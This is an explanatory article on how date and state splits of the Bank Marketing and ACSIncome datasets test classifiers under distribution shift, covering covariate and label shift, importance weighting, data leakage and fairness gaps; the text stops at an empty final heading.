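# Bank Marketing Split by Date and ACSIncome Split by State as Tests of Classifiers under Distribution Shift

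## What a test on later data or another state measures

A classifier is a program that sorts records into classes, for example by predicting whether a customer will buy or whether a person earns more than some amount. It learns from past records with known outcomes, and its users then apply it to records whose outcomes are unknown. Distribution shift is any statistical difference between those two sets of records. It is common because customers, prices and habits change and because organisations use models in new places. It can make a classifier much less accurate than its developers expected.

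Researchers study distribution shift by imitating it within a real dataset. They train a classifier on one part of the data, the source, and test it on a later or more distant part, the target. They often use two public datasets. Bank Marketing contains records of a Portuguese bank's telephone sales calls from 2008 to 2010, which researchers split by date. ACSIncome uses data from the US census survey to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and researchers split it by state or by year. Many methods for handling shift assume covariate shift, in which the mix of records changes but the relationship between a record and its outcome stays the same. The main question about these splits is whether they fit that assumption.

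### Random splits and their alternatives

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling the data, training on one part and counting the errors on the rest. This measures how the model performs on more records from the same pool. Shuffling spreads any changes during the collection period evenly across both parts, which makes them alike. If a model trains on a random half of three years of sales calls, its training data include calls from the final month.

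In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for medical researchers, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to treating a random split as a strength. The two parts share no patients, but they come from the same source, so it is wrong to call them independent. Splitting a small dataset leaves too few patients both to build the model and to judge it. If the dataset is very large, the model hardly overfits, so the held-back part adds almost nothing. Researchers can also be tempted to repeat the random split until the result looks good.

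The right split depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, gives the example of two people with the same transaction records. Alice wants to find past fraud for investigators to follow up. A random split suits her because the transactions she must judge come from the same historical pool as her training data, and a split by date would make her model look worse than it is. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. He has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would inflate the score of a model that uses clues about the period that future transactions won't contain.

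For uses like Bob's, the type of split can change both how well models score and which one ranks first. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev et al., 2024) assembled eight industrial datasets and compared time-ordered splits with shuffled splits of the same sizes. Performance was lower overall on the time-ordered test sets, and the ranking of the models changed. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, lost part of its lead over neural networks, possibly because it had been using clues about time in the shuffled data. *TabReD* also reviewed 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks, judged that 53 of the usable ones might drift over time, and found timestamps in only 15. This scarcity of dated records is probably one reason researchers so often reuse the same few datasets.

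A temporal split divides the data at a chosen date, with the earlier part used for training and the later part for testing. A geographic split divides it at a border instead. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) used temporal splits of photographs, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of scientific papers, and measured an average performance drop of 20% from the training period to the later one. They included a dataset only if performance on it fell substantially, so this figure does not estimate the usual drop over time.

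Collins and colleagues advise against splitting data by date or place when building a model for patients. A model trained on the older records may not reflect current patients or care, and a test on the older records covers only past patients and care. They prefer to build the model on all the data and then check the method by leaving out each region in turn. The developers of the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that a patient with covid-19 will deteriorate, did this with 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. The model's c statistic, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation, was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. The lost training data matters less in a study of how methods behave under shift, but leaving out each region in turn is still useful there, because nine regions give nine examples of a shift instead of the one that a single date or border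 gives.

### What can differ between source and target

X denotes everything the table records about a case, Y its outcome, Q the source distribution, and P the target distribution. The joint probability of X and Y equals the probability of X times the probability of Y given X, and also the probability of Y times the probability of X given Y. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors stays the same from Q to P.

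A real split can contain both covariate shift and Y|X shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs X changes while the chance of each outcome Y given X stays the same. For example, a bank might start to phone more pensioners, while pensioners with the same recorded details accept the offer as often as before. In Y|X shift, which many authors call concept shift, the chance of an outcome changes for the same recorded inputs. This happens if savings rates rise elsewhere and customers with identical records become harder to persuade.

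Tables are prone to Y|X shift because they often omit factors that affect the outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, contrast them with photographs, where the pixels usually contain most of what a person needs to name the object. A medical table may not record diet, exercise or smoking. If one of these differs between source and target, rows with the same recorded values can have different outcomes in the two datasets.

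A base-rate change is any change in the overall share of positive outcomes. It is easy to confuse with label shift, which strictly is one cause of such a change, where a class becomes more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, used medical diagnosis as their motivating case. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common while the symptoms of the sick and of the healthy stay the same. Y|X generally changes as a result, since a cough is stronger evidence of a disease when the disease is more common.

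González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) stress in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a change in the share of positives is not always label shift in this sense, because covariate shift can also change the share. Enabe and Provasi (2026) use the term more loosely in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, which uses both Bank Marketing and ACSIncome. They apply "label shift" to any difference between the two base rates. González and colleagues also point out that a change in class proportions meets the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift if positives and negatives never share the same inputs, though few tables of customers or workers meet that condition.

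Researchers can also create a shift themselves, so that they know its type. In what González and colleagues describe as the standard protocol for estimating class shares, the experimenter randomly discards members of one class to produce test samples with 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% positives. Random discarding doesn't change the distribution of inputs within each class, so the result is strict label shift. Liu and colleagues created a covariate shift from the census data. They split Californians into two groups at age 25, then drew 80% of the source from the younger group and 80% of the target from the older group. Age is one of the recorded inputs, so selecting people by age changes the distribution of X but not Y|X.

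Critics of the class-share protocol say that some of its samples are implausible, and few real populations do change from no positives to all positives. A natural shift avoids this criticism because it is already present in the data. For time-stamped data, however, González and colleagues list several drawbacks of natural shifts: there may be too few test periods for firm statistics, suitable datasets are rare and costly to make, and the shift is sometimes small. Researchers studying covariate shift also have to infer what type of shift they have, since nobody chose it.

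### Weighting the source to match the target

Suppose that a bank has last year's calls with their outcomes and this year's customer list without any. It wants the target risk, the error rate its classifier will have on this year's customers. Under covariate shift it can calculate that rate from last year's calls, by counting each one more or less heavily according to how common such customers have become. The identity behind this is

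R_P(h) = E_Q[r(X) · loss(h)], with r = dP_X/dQ_X.

Here h is the classifier, and loss(h) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. R_P(h) is the target risk, and E_Q is an average over the source. The importance weight r(X) is the ratio of the target input distribution to the source input distribution. A customer type that makes up 10% of the source and 30% of the target has a weight of 3.

The identity follows from a more general one. For any kind of shift, the average loss on the target equals the average over the source of the loss times the ratio of the two full distributions, inputs and outcomes together. That full ratio splits into two factors:

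p(x, y) / q(x, y) = [p(x) / q(x)] × [p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

The bank can estimate the first factor using only the inputs from both datasets. To estimate the second, it would need this year's outcomes, which it does not have. Assuming covariate shift sets the second factor to 1, leaving only r(X).

The calculation therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. If last year's calls included no students, reweighting them cannot supply evidence about students. The calculation also requires that Y|X has not changed. Unlabelled target data can reveal a failure of overlap, at least roughly, but they cannot show whether Y|X has changed. Enabe and Provasi accordingly assume in their framework that Y|X is unchanged and do not test this.

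In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy without assumptions that fix the target's Y|X, even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs. Covariate shift with overlap is one such assumption. Strict label shift is another, but it requires different weights, p(y)/q(y), which depend on the outcome instead of the inputs. Garg and colleagues constructed a case in which both assumptions fit the same source data and target inputs but imply different error rates, so no method can be right under both.

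*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the point to classifiers that output a set of possible classes with a guarantee that the true one is in it. Without target labels, a useful guarantee for every class again requires a restriction on the target's Y|X. The paper gives covariate shift and label shift as examples and does not settle whether other restrictions would also work.

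Even where both conditions hold, weighting costs precision. If a few source records carry most of the weight, the estimate depends on those few. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the n source records. With equal weights it equals n. If one record carries all the weight, it equals 1. In a large sample whose weights average 1, the fraction ESS/n approaches 1/E_Q[r²], so a handful of very large weights can use up most of a dataset.

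### Two targets with the same base rate

A small invented example shows how the types of shift differ. Every record belongs to group A or group B, and the group is the only input. The classifier is a fixed rule that predicts "no" for A and "yes" for B, so it misclassifies every positive in A and every negative in B. The last row of the table shows a strict label shift for comparison, and its figures are rounded.

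| | Share in A | Positive in A | Share in B | Positive in B | Base rate | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 18% | 18% |
| Target 1 | 20% | 10% | 80% | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Target 2 | 80% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Strict label shift | 70% | 27% | 30% | 77% | 42% | 26% |

Target 1 is a pure covariate shift. Group A falls from 80% to 20% of the records, so its members get a weight of 0.25. Group B rises from 20% to 80%, so its members get a weight of 4. The weighted source error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.10 for group A plus 0.2 × 4 × 0.50 for group B, or 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42, which matches the true target error of 42%. The effective sample fraction is 1/(0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4²), about 0.31, so 1,000 source records give an effective sample size of about 308.

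In Target 2, the groups keep their shares, but the people in group A change their behaviour. All the weights are therefore 1, and the estimate stays at 18% while the true error is 42%. The effective sample size is at its maximum, the full sample, because it depends only on the weights, which reflect only the inputs. An analyst without target outcomes would see no difference between the source and the target.

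The base rate also doesn't distinguish the two targets, since it rises from 18% to 42% in both. Neither target is a strict label shift, which would keep the share of positives who belong to group A at the source's 44%. That share is 5% in Target 1 and 76% in Target 2. An analyst who read the higher base rate as label shift would weight each source positive by about 2.3 and each negative by about 0.7, and would estimate an error of 26% for both targets, which is wrong for each. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and use covariate-shift weights on the last row of the table. The estimated error would then be 22%, but the true error is 26%.

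Target 2 may still be a covariate shift in a column that nobody recorded. Suppose group A contains two kinds of people, one never positive and the other positive half the time. If the second kind makes up a fifth of group A in the source and four fifths in the target, the positive rate in A rises from 10% to 40%, as in the table, although the rate within each kind stays the same. Importance weighting would recover the 42% if the data included that column, but without it the same change is a Y|X shift.

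Splitting a dataset by date or by state does not guarantee covariate shift, because it selects on everything that differs between the two sides, including wages, interest rates and habits that the table may not record. When Liu and colleagues chose Californians by age, they selected on a recorded input, so Y|X stayed the same by construction. Researchers who split by date or state can be sure that the shift is real, but they still have to find out what kind it is.

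## The Bank Marketing calls and their order in time

The type of shift in Bank Marketing depends on how the bank made its calls, which calls reached the public files, and what those files leave out. Agents at the contact centre of a Portuguese retail bank offered clients a long-term deposit, an account that pays interest on money left there for a fixed term. Most calls were outbound, with the agent phoning the client. In an inbound call, the client phoned about something else, and the agent received an alert that the client was on the campaign's list. The agent could then choose whether to make the offer, according to *Feature Selection Strategies for Improving Data-Driven Decision Support in Bank Telemarketing* (Moro, 2015), a doctoral thesis that Moro wrote while working at the bank.

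### From call reports to public files

In *A Data Mining Approach for Bank Telemarketing*, Moro, Cortez and Laureano explain why their data start in May 2008. The bank began using its calling software at the end of 2007, and the software's reports had a stable format by April 2008. The data cover 17 campaigns up to November 2010, with 79,354 contacts. A contact is one client in one campaign, however many calls it took.

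Contacts could end in 12 ways, including a wrong number, no answer, and a rescheduled call that never took place because the campaign had finished. In *Using Data Mining for Bank Direct Marketing* (2011), Moro, Laureano and Cortez kept only the 55,817 contacts in which the client accepted or refused, which raised the share of sales from 8.2% to 11.6%. They then dropped every contact with missing values, which left 45,211, of which 5,289 (11.7%) were sales. The base rate thus describes clients who accepted or refused, and it could change over time merely because more or fewer clients kept postponing a decision.

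Cortez and Moro (2012) released *Bank Marketing*, which records the 45,211 contacts with 16 inputs, such as the client's age, job, account balance and loans, the date and length of the last call, and the result of any earlier campaign. Moro, Cortez and Rita (2014) released a second file, *Bank Marketing (with social/economic context)*, with 41,188 contacts from the same period. It omits the balance and adds five national indicators: the number of people employed and its rate of change (both quarterly), consumer prices and consumer confidence (both monthly), and the daily three-month Euribor, a benchmark interest rate for lending between banks.

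Neither public file includes the direction of the call or the interest rate on offer, although the bank recorded both. The agents' script also differed between campaigns, and the bank did not store the conversations. If any of these changed, the public data could contain a Y|X shift, even if part of it could be treated as a change in inputs using the bank's own records.

### Rebuilding the year

Both public files give the month of the last call but not the year. The year can still be worked out, because the full files list the contacts in date order from May 2008 to November 2010. The analyst assigns 2008 to the first row, reads down the file and adds a year whenever the month number falls, for example from December (12) to January (1). If mᵢ is the month number in row i, the rule is

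year₁ = 2008; yearᵢ = yearᵢ₋₁ + 1 if mᵢ < mᵢ₋₁, and yearᵢ = yearᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The rule should add a year exactly twice and finish in November 2010. If the bank had stopped calling for twelve months or more, the rule would miss a new year, but the mistake would show up as a wrong final year. The economic indicators in the newer file allow a second check, since the price index should differ between May 2008 and May 2009.

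The older file also gives the day of the month, so an analyst can reconstruct the full date. The column list on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page calls this column "day_of_week", which can mislead, because Cortez and Moro define it as the day of the month.

Each full file comes with a 10% sample for slow algorithms, one of 4,521 rows and one of 4,119. The creators drew these samples at random and describe only the full files as ordered by date. If the rows of a sample are shuffled, training on the first part and testing on the last part is a random split. The year rule can detect shuffling, because it adds a year hundreds of times on shuffled months instead of twice. The sample of the older file is easy to use by mistake, because R Documentation's *Bank marketing data set* describes a copy with 4,521 rows that is distributed in an R package.

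Other copies change more than the order. *ECON 465 — Stage 1*, a course exercise, uses a version with 11,162 rows, of which 5,289 (47%) are sales. The full older file has the same number of sales, so whoever made the copy evidently kept every sale and discarded about 85% of the refusals. Its base rate therefore doesn't measure how often the bank's clients accepted. On OpenML, a site for sharing datasets, one version of Cortez and Moro's data belongs to a benchmark restricted to numerical inputs. The month is a category in the original, so such a copy may lack the column needed to rebuild the year.

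*Bank Marketing Data Dictionary* describes a repackaged copy that is more convenient for a temporal split. This copy adds the year to the older file's inputs and joins them to the five economic indicators. Every row has a year and month, so the split doesn't depend on the order of the rows. An analyst can check the added years against the original file with the same rule.

### Predicting the last year of calls

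The best-known test over time used a private version of the data that covers a longer period. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Predict the Success of Bank Telemarketing*, Moro, Cortez and Rita (2014) analysed 52,944 contacts from May 2008 to June 2013, of which 6,557 (12.38%) were sales. The researchers must have removed or reclassified some of the older contacts, because this version contains 46,387 refusals, whereas the earlier collection already had 49,318 by November 2010.

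The researchers reserved the last 1,293 contacts, from July 2012 to June 2013, for a final test, and used the preceding 51,651 to choose the inputs and models. A campaign manager at the bank helped reduce 150 candidate inputs to 69. An automated search then reduced these to 22 by testing related inputs in groups and keeping the groups that improved the predictions. At this stage, the researchers repeatedly trained on a random two thirds of the earlier contacts and validated on the remaining third.

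Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen refuser. It is the same quantity as the c statistic in the covid-19 example.

For the final year, they used a rolling window. They trained a model on the 20,000 most recent contacts and predicted the outcomes of the next 10. They then added those 10, with their actual outcomes, to the training data, removed the 10 oldest contacts, and trained again. Covering the whole year took 130 rounds. They calculated one AUC from all the predictions.

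| Model | AUC, random validation | AUC, last year |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Logistic regression | 0.900 | 0.715 |
| Support vector machine | 0.891 | 0.767 |
| Decision tree | 0.833 | 0.757 |

The neural network remained the best, but logistic regression fell from second place to last. The decision tree lost the least.

### What the fall in AUC measures

The neural network's AUC fell by 0.135, which is too much to attribute to the small test set. A standard formula that treats the contacts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.013 for the last year's AUC. However, the fall does not measure distribution shift alone, because the two tests also differed in other ways.

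Moro and colleagues had expected a decrease. They had chosen the inputs and network size by performance on the validation data, which tends to inflate the validation score, and fixed those choices before testing on new contacts. However, each validation set had about 17,000 contacts, so this tuning alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The input selection results suggest another possible reason. With the first six groups of inputs, the network's validation AUC was 0.810. It rose to 0.927 with the addition of three inputs from the bank's client profiles: a security classification, whether the client held a bundle of products, and a general profile based on assets and risk. The last year's AUC of 0.794 is close to the validation score without these inputs. The profiles may have become less informative, which would be a real shift. The random split may also have let the network exploit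 patterns that did not carry over, such as those from repeated contacts with the same client on both sides of the split. Repeating the rolling test without the profile inputs would help distinguish these explanations.

Constant retraining, by contrast, may have raised the result of 0.794, because the rolling model kept learning from new outcomes. A bank that trained a model once in June 2012 and left it unchanged might have done worse. But new outcomes entered the training data slowly. Even in the final round, only 1,290 of the 20,000 training contacts, about 6%, came from the test year. Moro and colleagues also tried windows of 19,000 and 21,000 contacts and got very similar results, but these sizes are too close to 20,000 to show whether a much shorter window would have helped.

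The amount of training data also differed, since the random validation used about 34,400 contacts for training. Even a fair comparison of AUCs would not identify the type of shift. If the clients called in the last year resembled one another more than earlier clients did, they would be harder to rank even if Y|X had stayed the same.

### The rise in sales

The base rate also changed a lot, which the main AUC figures do not show. Moro and colleagues report that, at a cutoff of 0.5, the neural network correctly predicted 350 sales and 617 refusals in the last year, missed 186 sales, and wrongly predicted 140 sales. That year's 1,293 contacts therefore included 350 + 186 = 536 sales, or 41.5%.

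Their other performance measure confirms this. The ALIFT is the area under a curve that shows what share of all buyers the bank would reach by calling clients in the order of the model's ranking. If π is the share of sales, the two measures are related by

ALIFT = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC.

The neural network's AUC of 0.794 and ALIFT of 0.672 give π ≈ 0.415, and the figures for the other three models also give between 41% and 42%. Subtracting the last year's sales from the total leaves a base rate of 11.7% for the preceding four years, so the share of calls that ended in a sale more than tripled.

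The network predicted 490 sales, or 38% of the contacts, although most of its training data came from years when sales were much rarer. The inputs must therefore have reflected at least part of the rise in the sales rate. This would be expected if covariate shift caused much of the rise, but Y|X may also have changed.

The number of calls also fell. The bank's data contain 51,651 contacts for the first 50 months, or about 1,030 a month, but only 108 a month for the last year. The decline began well before that last year. In the older public file, Enabe and Provasi count 42,093 of the 45,211 contacts in the first 18 months, the period they use as source data. Splitting these data by date therefore compares a period of mass calling with one of much lighter calling.

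The reason the bank made fewer calls is unclear. According to Moro and colleagues, it called everyone in its database without filtering clients, which is hard to reconcile with 108 contacts a month unless campaigns had become rare or their lists short. Shorter lists might have raised the success rate if they contained more promising clients. A larger share of inbound calls could also have raised it. The researchers fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions, in which inbound calls had a 25 percentage point higher chance of a sale. Both explanations are guesses, because the published figures do not show how the lists or the mix of calls changed from year to year.

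The effect of the financial crisis on the bank's aims is better documented. In their paper on the earlier campaigns, Moro and colleagues describe how credit from international markets became scarcer, so banks competed for their own clients' savings. This explains why the bank wanted to sell deposits, but not how much the crisis changed clients' willingness to buy them.

Euribor provides the clearest proposed link between the economy and the clients' decisions. It ranged from about 5.0% to 0.6% in the data used to build the model, and the network predicted more sales when it was lower. This is surprising, because deposit rates tend to follow Euribor and a lower rate makes saving less rewarding. Moro and colleagues cite research published by the National Bank of Belgium, which found that the relationship between deposit rates and saving was weakly positive before 2008 and negative afterwards.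 They suggest that people may have saved more because they feared a long recession.

This reversal happened at about the time the calls began, so although it resembles a Y|X shift, nearly all the data come from after it. If the reversed relationship then stayed stable, the later rise in sales could be a covariate shift in a table that includes Euribor, because the rate fell while clients responded to each level of it as before. The call data are not enough to determine whether this happened, because Euribor fell over the same years in which the bank changed its calling and the recession deepened.

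Nielsen, Salmerón and coauthors found similar changes at another European bank. In its client data from April 2007 to March 2014, the changing economic climate appeared as drift. This makes an economic cause plausible here, but it is not evidence about the Portuguese clients.

### Economic indicators as a clock

The national indicators have the same value for every client called on the same day, so a model can use them to infer when a call took place. The number of people employed is a quarterly figure, so it can take at most 11 values in the public data, which span 11 calendar quarters. With a random split, a model can learn each quarter's success rate from the training data and apply it to test calls from the same quarter, without learning anything about how employment affects saving.

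The results of Moro and colleagues are consistent with this. They ranked Euribor as the most important input to the finished network, with about 17% of the total importance. But adding the whole group of economic indicators raised the validation AUC only from 0.927 to 0.929. The network already had the calendar month and the national average deposit rate, which changes monthly, and these probably indicated the approximate date without Euribor. Three interest-rate inputs alone, including that national average, gave an AUC of 0.781.

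If a temporal split ends the source before the target begins, many values of the economic indicators occur in only one of them. Overlap then fails, and a model can only extrapolate to the new economic conditions. Removing the indicators can restore overlap among the remaining inputs, but any effect of the economy on clients with otherwise identical records then becomes a Y|X shift. The choice between the two public files can therefore affect which type of shift the split appears to contain.

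The inputs about earlier campaigns may also indicate the date, though less precisely. A client can have a recorded result from a previous campaign only after the bank has run one, so these results are likely to become more common over the years. In the older file, 81.7% of contacts have no previous result.

### Call duration

The length of the last call causes a more serious problem, because the bank learns it only when the call ends, and by then it also knows the outcome. A client who wants the deposit stays on the line to hear the details, and a call of zero seconds cannot produce a sale. Moro and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use this input only for benchmarks and to remove it from any realistic predictive model.

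In the 2011 analysis by Moro and colleagues, call duration was the most important input to the best model, a support vector machine with an AUC of 0.938. That figure reflects the information leaked by duration, and the model was tested only on random splits, not on later calls. For the 2014 paper, the team removed the duration of the final call but kept the total duration of earlier calls to the same client in the same campaign, which the bank knows before it phones again.

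Using duration can also give misleading results in tests of methods that are supposed to work without target outcomes. Suppose that calls ending in a sale last 10 minutes on average and other calls last 3. If the share of sales rises from 12% to 40%, the average duration rises from 3.8 to 5.8 minutes, even if the bank calls the same kinds of client. A weighting method that uses the target durations will give more weight to long source calls, which include most of the sales. It will seem to have adjusted for the higher base rate without using target outcomes, although the durations contain information about them. This concern applies to Enabe and Provasi's test because duration is among the inputs whose averages their weights must match.

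### A split by month that mixes the years

Splitting the data by calendar month does not necessarily separate the past from the future. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) held out the contacts from September to December of every year and trained on those from the other eight months. The training data include calls from as late as August 2010, while the test data go back to September 2008. Of the 11 held-out months, only the last three, September to November 2010, come after all the training data.

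The split does contain a shift, since 11.33% of the 25,698 training contacts were sales, compared with 19.79% of the 4,790 held-out contacts. But this difference reflects both the season and the campaigns the bank ran in those months. The 2011 analysis found that sales were more likely in the last month of each quarter (March, June, September and December), and two of these months fall in the held-out period. The training data also includes economic conditions from after most of the test calls, which gives the model an advantage.

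Singh and colleagues also dropped 10,700 contacts with missing values, about a quarter of the data. The three groups add up to 41,188, so the paper used the newer public file, which has the same total. That file labels missing values "unknown", and its creators say researchers can treat this label as an ordinary category. Dropping the contacts with missing values changes the mix of clients in both the training and test data.

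They found that accuracy fell by 10–15% for some models and datasets, including Bank Marketing. The change in the base rate alone could account for much of a drop of that size. A rule that always predicts a refusal would be right for 88.7% of the training contacts and 80.2% of the held-out ones, a drop of 8.5 percentage points, even though it ignores the inputs and so can't be affected by a change in how they relate to the outcome.

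## The ACSIncome task and transfer between states and years

The bank's calls come from one company and one period, so they offer few separate shifts to study. The American Community Survey offers many more. The US Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and federal law requires them to answer. The bureau publishes some respondents' records, one row per person, as the Public Use Microdata Sample. Researchers can train a classifier on records from one state or year and test it on records from any other.

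### The dataset that ACSIncome replaced

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced ACSIncome to replace UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 census survey, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness, the study of how models treat groups such as men and women, had used UCI Adult, although its exact source was undocumented. Ding and colleagues traced it to the Current Population Survey and rebuilt it with 49,531 rows. Their version includes each person's actual income, whereas UCI Adult records only whether it exceeded $50,000.

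The actual incomes make it possible to test how much earlier results depended on the $50,000 threshold. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A logistic regression trained on UCI Adult was right for 85% of people overall, but for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Models often do worse on disadvantaged groups, but this one did better because nearly nine in ten people in these groups earned less than $50,000, so predicting an income below the threshold was usually correct.

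Ding and colleagues then varied the threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000. This changed the model's accuracy, the differences between groups, and the accuracy lost by removing those differences. Making the model predict high incomes equally often for men and women reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

Their replacement is Folktables, a software package that downloads the survey records and turns them into prediction tasks. ACSIncome is one of its five ready-made tasks, and the others concern public health insurance, employment, moving house and commuting time.

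### Inputs, filters and baselines

In ACSIncome, the outcome is positive if a person's total yearly income is above $50,000. The ten inputs are age, class of worker (such as private employee or self-employed), education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the head of the household, usual weekly working hours, sex and race. The task includes people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week in the past year and had an income of at least $100.

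The state is not an input in ACSIncome, but OpenML distributes a copy of the 2018 data that adds a column for the state code. An analyst should remove this column before training, because otherwise a test on a new state gives the model a code that was not in the training data.

Ding and colleagues provide the task for 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets. Their paper gives 1,664,500 rows for the 2018 national data but 1,599,229 in a later comparison, so researchers who repeat its experiments should report their own count.

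| Classifier | Accuracy, US 2018 |
|---|---|
| Always predict "no" | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression | 77.1% |
| Boosted decision trees | 79.7% |

The first row implies a base rate of 36.9%. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, are 16.6 percentage points more accurate than the constant prediction. Ding and colleagues believe that a well-tuned model of this kind comes close to the lowest error possible with these inputs. If so, even the best classifier would misclassify about a fifth of people without any shift, because people with the same ten recorded values have different incomes.

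The baseline also depends on the experimental setup. Elsewhere in the paper, boosted trees reach 80.8% and 81.7% on national data for 2018. A difference of one or two percentage points between papers is therefore weak evidence about shift.

### From one state to another

For their main test of transfer, Ding and colleagues trained separate boosted-tree models on data from California, Texas, Indiana and New York. They tested each model on held-out records from its own state and on records from the other 49 states. They measured accuracy and the demographic parity gap, which here is the share of white people predicted to have a high income minus the same share for Black people.

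Compared with the home state, accuracy was lower in some states and higher in others, and the racial gap widened in some and narrowed in others.

A population in which few people earn more than $50,000 is easier to classify, as with Black people and women in UCI Adult, so a model can be more accurate in a new state without being well suited to it. A fairer test is to compare it with a model trained in that state. Ding and colleagues made a related comparison for the whole country, in which one national model classified 81.7% of people correctly and separate models for each state classified 82.8% correctly.

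This gain of 1.1 points could come from a Y|X shift, since a separate model for each state can learn how a degree or an occupation relates to income there. But covariate shift could also produce it, because the boosted models had only five trees each, and a model that small may do better when it only has to fit the kinds of workers common in one state.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measured how well single inputs predicted income for different groups in each of the 50 states. In Hawaii, for example, marital status improved the predictions about twice as much for one group as for the other, and the imbalance varied between states. This suggests that income depends on the inputs differently in different states, but it is not conclusive, because the link between one input and income can also change when the mix of the other nine inputs changes.

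Ding and colleagues also tested whether a fairness correction fitted in one state works in others. The correction gives each of two racial groups its own cut-off on the model's score, so that the model predicts a high income equally often for both. It closed the gap between the groups' rates in the state where they fitted it, but the gap could reopen in another state because the right cut-offs depend on how scores are distributed within each group, which differs between states.

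Even when applied in its home state, the correction reduced accuracy by less than 1% for some states and by nearly 5% for others. Fitting a separate correction for each state gave an overall accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for a single national correction, and both approaches left a racial gap of less than one percentage point.

### From 2014 to 2018

Shifts over time had a more regular effect than shifts between states. Ding and colleagues trained a national model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed nearly constant, with and without fairness corrections. They left open why the results were more stable over time.

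Part of the explanation is that a fixed model's predictions depend only on the inputs, so its demographic parity gap can change only if the inputs change within a racial group. Accuracy also depends on the outcomes. If people with the same recorded values became more likely to earn over $50,000 while the inputs hardly changed, accuracy could fall but the gap would hardly change.

That would be a Y|X shift, and inflation is an obvious possible cause. The pattern does not prove this, since several changes in the inputs could have cancelled out. The difference between the groups in the share of actual high earners whom the model identified also stayed nearly constant. The argument does not explain this result, because that measure depends on outcomes.

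### One threshold at different levels of pay

The task uses $50,000 in every state and year, whatever that sum buys. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that people with the same ten recorded values have a median income m, and that the logarithm of their income follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their chance of earning more than a threshold T is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Φ(ln(m/T) / 0.5),

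where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is $48,000 and T is $50,000, the chance is 47%, and the best prediction is "no". In a state where all pay is 10% higher, m is $52,800, the chance is 54%, and the best prediction is "yes". For workers with a median income of $25,000, the same rise in pay increases the chance only from 8% to 12%, so "no" remains the best prediction. The errors caused by this shift are therefore concentrated among people near the threshold.

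This model depends only on the ratio of m to T, so raising all pay by 10% has the same effect as lowering the threshold to about $45,500. If higher pay only offsets higher rents and prices, workers are no better off, but more of them count as high earners.

Inflation works in the same way. If pay keeps up with inflation of 2% a year, it rises by about 8% between 2014 and 2018. The effect is greater over longer periods. About 76% of people in the 1994 data earned $50,000 or less, compared with 63.1% in the 2018 task. The two surveys select people differently, so inflation and pay growth may not account for all of this change.

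An analyst could adjust the threshold for prices or set it at each state's median income. Fairlearn's *acs income* page notes that Folktables lets users choose any threshold. A local threshold would remove a uniform difference in pay, but it would also change the task to predicting who earns more than others in their state. It would not correct for an occupation that paid unusually well in one state.

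Two other studies avoid the $50,000 threshold. *FedCF* (2025) divides income into four brackets, and *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) predicts the logarithm of income. Both keep more information about income, but neither by itself adjusts for living costs.

Even with a suitable threshold, the inputs omit much that affects pay. The survey records citizenship, English proficiency and disability, but ACSIncome leaves these out, along with where in the state a person lives and how many weeks they worked. Someone who worked 40 hours a week for ten weeks can therefore have the same inputs as a full-year employee. If these omitted variables differ between states, the difference appears as a Y|X shift.

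State laws can also matter. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) used the public health insurance task, training on California and testing on eight states. In five of them, its new method had the best F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. It did worse in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where coverage was much less common. A likely reason is that these three states had not extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to most poor adults, so someone there could have the same record as a Californian but not qualify for the same insurance.

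### Bounds on how far a fairness gap can grow

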